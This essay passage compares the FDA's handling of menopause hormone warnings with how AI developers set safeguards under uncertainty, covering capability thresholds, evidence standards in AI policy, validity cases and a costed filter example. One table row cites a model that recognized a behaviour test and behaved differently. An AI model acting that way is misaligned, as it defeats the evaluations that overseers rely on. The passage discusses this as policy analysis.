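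In July 2025 an FDA panel urged the agency to drop the warnings, and in November HHS announced that the FDA would. According to *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies for menopause* (Eglovitch, 2025), the boxed warnings will no longer mention heart disease, breast cancer or probable dementia. Warnings about heart disease and breast cancer will stay further down the label, but the dementia warning will be removed completely, as will the advice to use the lowest effective dose for the shortest time. Estrogen-only products that act on the whole body will keep their boxed warning about cancer of the uterine lining.

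The FDA approved the first six new labels on 12 February 2026 (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA approves labeling changes for six menopausal hormone therapy products*). The six products cover four categories, from combined therapy to vaginal estrogen, and the FDA says that 29 companies have proposed changes. On 30 October it approved three more labels, all for skin patches, bringing the total to nine. EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) cites a *Guardian* report that the agency did not convene an advisory committee on these labels and that officials said they could provide the supporting evidence later.

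Former members of the WHI trials' safety board objected in *JAMA* in February 2026 and asked for a proper advisory panel. The WHI takes no position on the boxed warning, but its *WHI responds to FDA removal of black box warning on hormonal therapies* (2025) notes that no trial of similar size has since changed the balance of risks and benefits for oral hormones. It still advises the lowest dose for the shortest time needed.

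The new labels seem to have changed behaviour quickly. Demand for patches rose after February, and manufacturers now make twice as many as a year ago. Some patients still can't get them, and CBS News' *Estrogen patch shortage prompts doctors, lawmakers to seek FDA action* (2026) describes calls for the FDA to recognize a shortage. Ungar (2026), in *There's new guidance on menopause symptoms like hot flashes*, also reports a growing consensus among specialists that doctors should treat these symptoms rather than leave women to endure them.

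### The dispute over what the retreat cost

A speaker told the FDA's panel that 50,000 American women had died over ten years because they went without estrogen. The figure comes from a 2013 study in which Philip Sarrel and colleagues looked at women in their fifties who had had a hysterectomy. They took the difference in death rates between women of that age given estrogen and those given placebo in the WHI's estrogen-only trial, and applied it to the fall in hormone use.

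The Women's Health Initiative objects that the estimate ignores the women aged 60 to 79 in the same trial. That objection is weak, since the question is about women in their fifties and the effect on deaths did seem to vary with age. Its other objection, that the difference was not statistically significant, is much stronger. Multiplying an uncertain difference by a very large number of women gives an equally uncertain number of deaths, which could be zero. The significant difference between younger and older women in that trial doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because comparing age groups can't establish that estrogen saved lives.

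The possible benefit of the retreat is also disputed. Breast cancer rates in the United States dropped sharply after 2002, and Peter Ravdin and colleagues argued in 2007 that this was mainly because women had stopped taking hormones, especially the combination. Another speaker at the panel dismissed the drop as the result of a change in how government analysts handled the data. The WHI replies that this explanation doesn't fit how the cancer registry codes cases, and that nobody has found a technical flaw in the 2007 analysis.

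The direction of the drop fits the combined-pill trial, but its size is harder to explain. A national trend can't separate the effect of hormones from that of other changes, such as fewer women having mammograms. And since the extra risk persisted after women stopped the pill, some of the benefit of stopping should have come later. Nobody can say with confidence whether the decline in hormone use prevented more deaths than it caused, and how much the label contributed to either total is unknown.

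Two faults in the FDA's decision are clear without those totals. First, the agency put the WHI's findings on the labels of products that no large trial had tested. A precaution for those products may have been reasonable in 2003, but the label could have told doctors that it was only a precaution. Second, the agency set no date for reviewing the warning. The estrogen-only trial showed a better balance of benefit and harm in 2004, which was an obvious occasion for a review, but the boxed warnings stayed for another 21 years.

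The removal has the same faults. The plan removes the same statements from vaginal estrogen, to which the trial results may never have applied, and from the combined pill, which the first trial tested. The announcement gives no date for checking the effects.

### Safeguards before the danger is established

AI developers try to avoid improvising such decisions by tying safeguards to capability thresholds in advance. For example, a developer might commit to stronger safeguards for any model that can give someone with basic technical training serious help with a biological weapon. But a test can leave it unclear whether a model has reached the threshold, and the developer still has to decide whether to release it and with which safeguards.

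Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had reached the company's threshold for biological and similar weapons, but said it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore applied its stricter rules, which included filters to block help with such weapons and tighter security to prevent theft of the model. OpenAI followed the same reasoning when it took its precaution with ChatGPT agent in July.

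Both companies began to act when they couldn't rule out danger, instead of waiting for proof of it. Their models' benchmark scores were no longer low enough to reassure them, and waiting would have meant releasing the models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic also expected to learn from running the filters, and said it might relax them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

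The Active Site trial's inconclusive result doesn't show that the companies were wrong, since they had to decide before the result was available. The greater abilities of later models also don't prove that Claude Opus 4 needed the filters.

### Regular trials and early safeguards

Luca Righetti, who helped run that trial, drew policy lessons from it in a personal post for METR. He proposes twice-yearly laboratory trials to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on every release still mean what people take them to mean. AI companies could fund the trials jointly, or government institutes could run them. If policymakers needed continuous evidence, researchers could keep one trial going and recruit new participants as new models came out.

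Righetti also separates when to start building a safeguard from when to have it working reliably, two decisions that companies tend to merge. Recent filters for chemical and biological questions probably took teams of engineers months to build. A company that starts only after a trial has found danger must either delay the model or release it without a tested safeguard. Starting early lets the company try the filter on real customers and adjust it to refuse fewer harmless scientific questions. Righetti wants companies to think beforehand about which trial results would lead them to put the filter into full use.

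The plan accepts some months of higher risk between trials. Righetti considers this tolerable only if the company can reverse the release (which rules out downloadable models), misuse in the meantime is unlikely, and the next trial is not too far off. Even if the model stays on the company's own servers, reversing the release doesn't undo its consequences, because tightening a filter in June doesn't take back an answer somebody received in March.

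Trials of this size also can't rule out small gains. The Active Site trial could rule out only a gain of more than about 6 percentage points in the share of novices who completed all the core tasks. If a gain of 2 points would already be unacceptable, a twice-yearly trial with 150 people would usually miss it, and the company would need some other reason to relax its safeguards.

### How much evidence policy should require

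Governments face the same problem when they write rules for all developers. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that a "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of the risk it addresses. They warned that laws passed without a clear understanding of the risk might do more harm than good.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that a very high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies decide what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Companies may even avoid writing down dangers they notice, because lawyers warn that the documents can be used against them in court. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and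 there is no data on disasters that have not yet happened.

Casper and colleagues' solution separates *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with an AI system, from *process* rules, which govern how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register large models, report incidents or let outsiders assess risks. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules.

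They also criticize the 2024 statement for not disclosing five authors' company affiliations. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) states that policy must also help generate evidence, and that disagreement among experts can prompt policymakers to speed up research. The two sides still disagree mainly about how strong the evidence must be before a government restricts a model, and neither side gives a number.

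Casper and colleagues are right that process rules are especially suitable when nobody knows whether a laboratory result holds in ordinary use, since a duty to report incidents collects evidence from ordinary use. They are less convincing when they treat the burden of such rules as minor. Their example of a process rule is a nutrition label. The FDA's boxed warning was also just information on a package, yet it may have helped to deter millions of women from a treatment. A rule that places little burden on developers can still change what everyone else does, so it also needs a defined scope and a review date.

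### A written case for relying on a result

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) makes a more detailed proposal. Any institution that uses AI to make important judgements about people should write a *validity case*, a document that sets out the exact claim behind a decision and the evidence for it. In one example, an employer uses software to predict how long applicants will stay in a job, treats a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and rejects the applicant. Even an accurate prediction would not show that the person lacks diligence, or that rejecting such people improves hiring, so each of these claims needs its own evidence.

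The document must explain why the evidence applies to these people in this setting, what could undermine it, which changes require a new check and who can suspend use. An assessor then reaches one of four findings. These findings also fit dangerous-capability tests well, as the examples in the last column show, although the proposal wasn't written for such tests.

| Finding | Required response | Example from AI safety |
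|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reword or withdraw it | "The model is safe", with no harm, user or setting named |
| The claim is clear but the evidence is insufficient | Get more evidence, narrow the use or don't rely on the claim | A trial on novices, cited to show that experts gain nothing |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, and monitor it | A test with filters on, cited for a release with the same filters |
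| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspend reliance, investigate and reconsider past decisions | A clean behaviour test, after researchers find that the model recognized it and behaved differently |

The second finding needs care when it is applied to danger. In hiring, not relying on a weak claim protects the applicant. With a reassuring safety result, it stops the developer from using the result to justify removing a safeguard. With an alarming one, it could be misread as permission to ignore the alarm. Mukundan and colleagues offer a better test for such cases, which is whether the same action would be justified under each explanation the evidence leaves open. If a filter that takes little effort to add makes sense whether or not the alarm is real, the developer can add it without settling that question first.

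They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether validity cases improve decisions, and that a completed template guarantees nothing. They also warn that a limit recorded only in technical documents may not affect what staff do, just as the hormone trial's sentence about symptoms did not affect practice.

### Working out whether a safeguard is worth its cost

When the action differs between explanations, the decision depends on how likely each one is. Suppose a developer must decide whether to keep a filter on biology questions for another year. All the numbers in this example are invented. The filter costs $20 million a year, counting both engineering and the useful answers it blocks. The harm it guards against would cost $10 billion. If the filter prevents that harm completely, the rule is:

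*keep the safeguard if probability of harm × cost of harm > cost of the safeguard*

The two sides are equal at a probability of 0.2 percent, or one in 500.

A study has found that the model gives novices no clear help. The developer estimates that the yearly probability of harm is 0.05 percent if this result carries over to the people who might misuse the model, and 1 percent if it doesn't. Then:

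*probability of harm = (chance that the result carries over × 0.05%) + (chance that it does not × 1%)*

| Chance that the result carries over | Probability of harm | Expected cost without the filter | Keep the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.10% | $10 million | No |
| 90% | 0.15% | $15 million | No |
| 80% | 0.24% | $24 million | Yes |
| 70% | 0.34% | $34 million | Yes |

A developer should keep the filter unless they are more than about 84 percent sure that the reassuring result carries over. A developer who is 80 percent sure should therefore still keep it.

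Doubt has the opposite effect on an alarming result. Suppose the study had found a large gain for novices, so that the probability of harm is 1 percent if the result carries over and 0.05 percent if it doesn't. The filter is then worth keeping if the chance that the result carries over is above 16 percent. The developer needs far more confidence in a reassuring result before removing the filter than in an alarming one before keeping it, but only because the filter costs little compared with the harm. If the filter cost $80 million, the developer would need to be about 21 percent confident that a reassuring result carries over before removing it, and about 79 percent confident that an alarming one does before keeping it.

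If the filter prevents only half the harm, the break-even probability doubles to 0.4 percent, and the filter is no longer justified even in the last row of the table.

The cost of the harm can matter more than whether the study's result carries over. If the harm would cost $1 billion, the break-even probability is 2 percent, and the filter isn't worth keeping even if the study is no evidence about real misuse. If it would cost $100 billion, the break-even probability is 0.02 percent, and the filter is worth keeping even if the result carries over perfectly. Doubt about whether the result carries over can change the decision only if the cost is between these figures. People who disagree about a study may therefore be disagreeing about how bad the harm would be.

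The developer can use the same numbers to estimate what a better study would be worth. At a 70 percent chance of carry-over, it keeps the filter and pays $20 million. If a new study could settle the question immediately, the developer would have a 70 percent chance of dropping the filter and accepting an expected harm of $5 million, and a 30 percent chance of still paying $20 million. That averages $9.5 million, which is $10.5 million less than it pays now, so the study would be worth up to $10.5 million. A study that took six months could save only half of that, $5.25 million, which is still well above the $1.9 million that the Active Site trial cost. A real study would be worth less than these figures because it would leave some doubt.

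Nobody has reliable values for the probabilities in such a calculation, and a developer that wants to drop a filter can choose numbers that favour dropping it. If the developer writes the numbers down, an outsider can at least see which one the decision depends on and try a different value.

### Why the default differs from medicine

Regulators normally keep a new drug off the market until trials have shown that it works and that its benefits outweigh its harms. AI developers usually release a new model unless their tests give them a reason to hold it back or restrict it.

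There are good reasons for part of this difference. A drug has a stated use, so a regulator can ask for a trial of that use, but no trial could cover everything people do with a general-purpose model. A long trial would also finish after the model was out of date. Finally, a company can change a model on its own servers for every user within a day, whereas a drug company can't recall doses that patients have already swallowed.

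Other differences call for more caution than medicine uses. A drug's side effects fall mainly on patients, who agreed to take it and may benefit from it. The victims of a biological attack may never have used the model that helped the attacker. For downloadable models, the better default is medicine's, which requires the maker to provide the evidence first.

The comparison can also mislead developers into leaving out a safeguard, such as a filter, because they lack good evidence for it. A doctor without good evidence for a new drug can keep the patient on the usual treatment. For the developer, the new and untested thing is the model, and the filter limits people's exposure to it. Demanding proof of danger before adding a filter therefore reverses the medical rule. Medicine also restricts drugs on weaker evidence than it needs to recommend them, as it did with flecainide after CAST. The damage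 in that case came later, when people treated the precaution as settled.

### A decision record

Writing a short record on the day of the decision makes that less likely. The first column of answers below shows what the FDA could have written in 2003, and the second gives answers for the invented filter.

| | Hormone warning, 2003 | Biology filter, invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the evidence | One combined pill, taken by women aged 50 to 79 to prevent disease | Novices using one model version for eight weeks |
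| Action | Boxed warning on that pill; a note on other products that no large trial has tested them | Keep the filter on detailed laboratory help; give verified researchers an exemption |
| Where the action goes beyond the evidence, and why | The note covers other products, as a precaution | The filter covers practised users, because the developer sees a 30% chance that the result does not carry over to them |
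| Reversibility | The FDA can change the label, but women may not return to treatment | The developer can change the filter in a day, but can't withdraw answers already given |
| Review date | When the estrogen-only trial reports, and in any case within three years | 1 June 2027, or earlier if a retest trigger is met |
| Who decides | The FDA, after a public advisory committee | A named executive, with an outside reviewer who can suspend access |

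The row on reversibility should cover whether the action's effects can be undone, as well as the action. The FDA could have reworded its label at any time, but it could not quickly restore the training that medical schools had dropped.

The record should also specify what happens if nobody carries out the review. A safeguard against a severe and permanent harm should stay in place until somebody decides to remove it. A burdensome precaution against a milder harm should instead expire, so that anyone who wants to keep it has to produce evidence for it.
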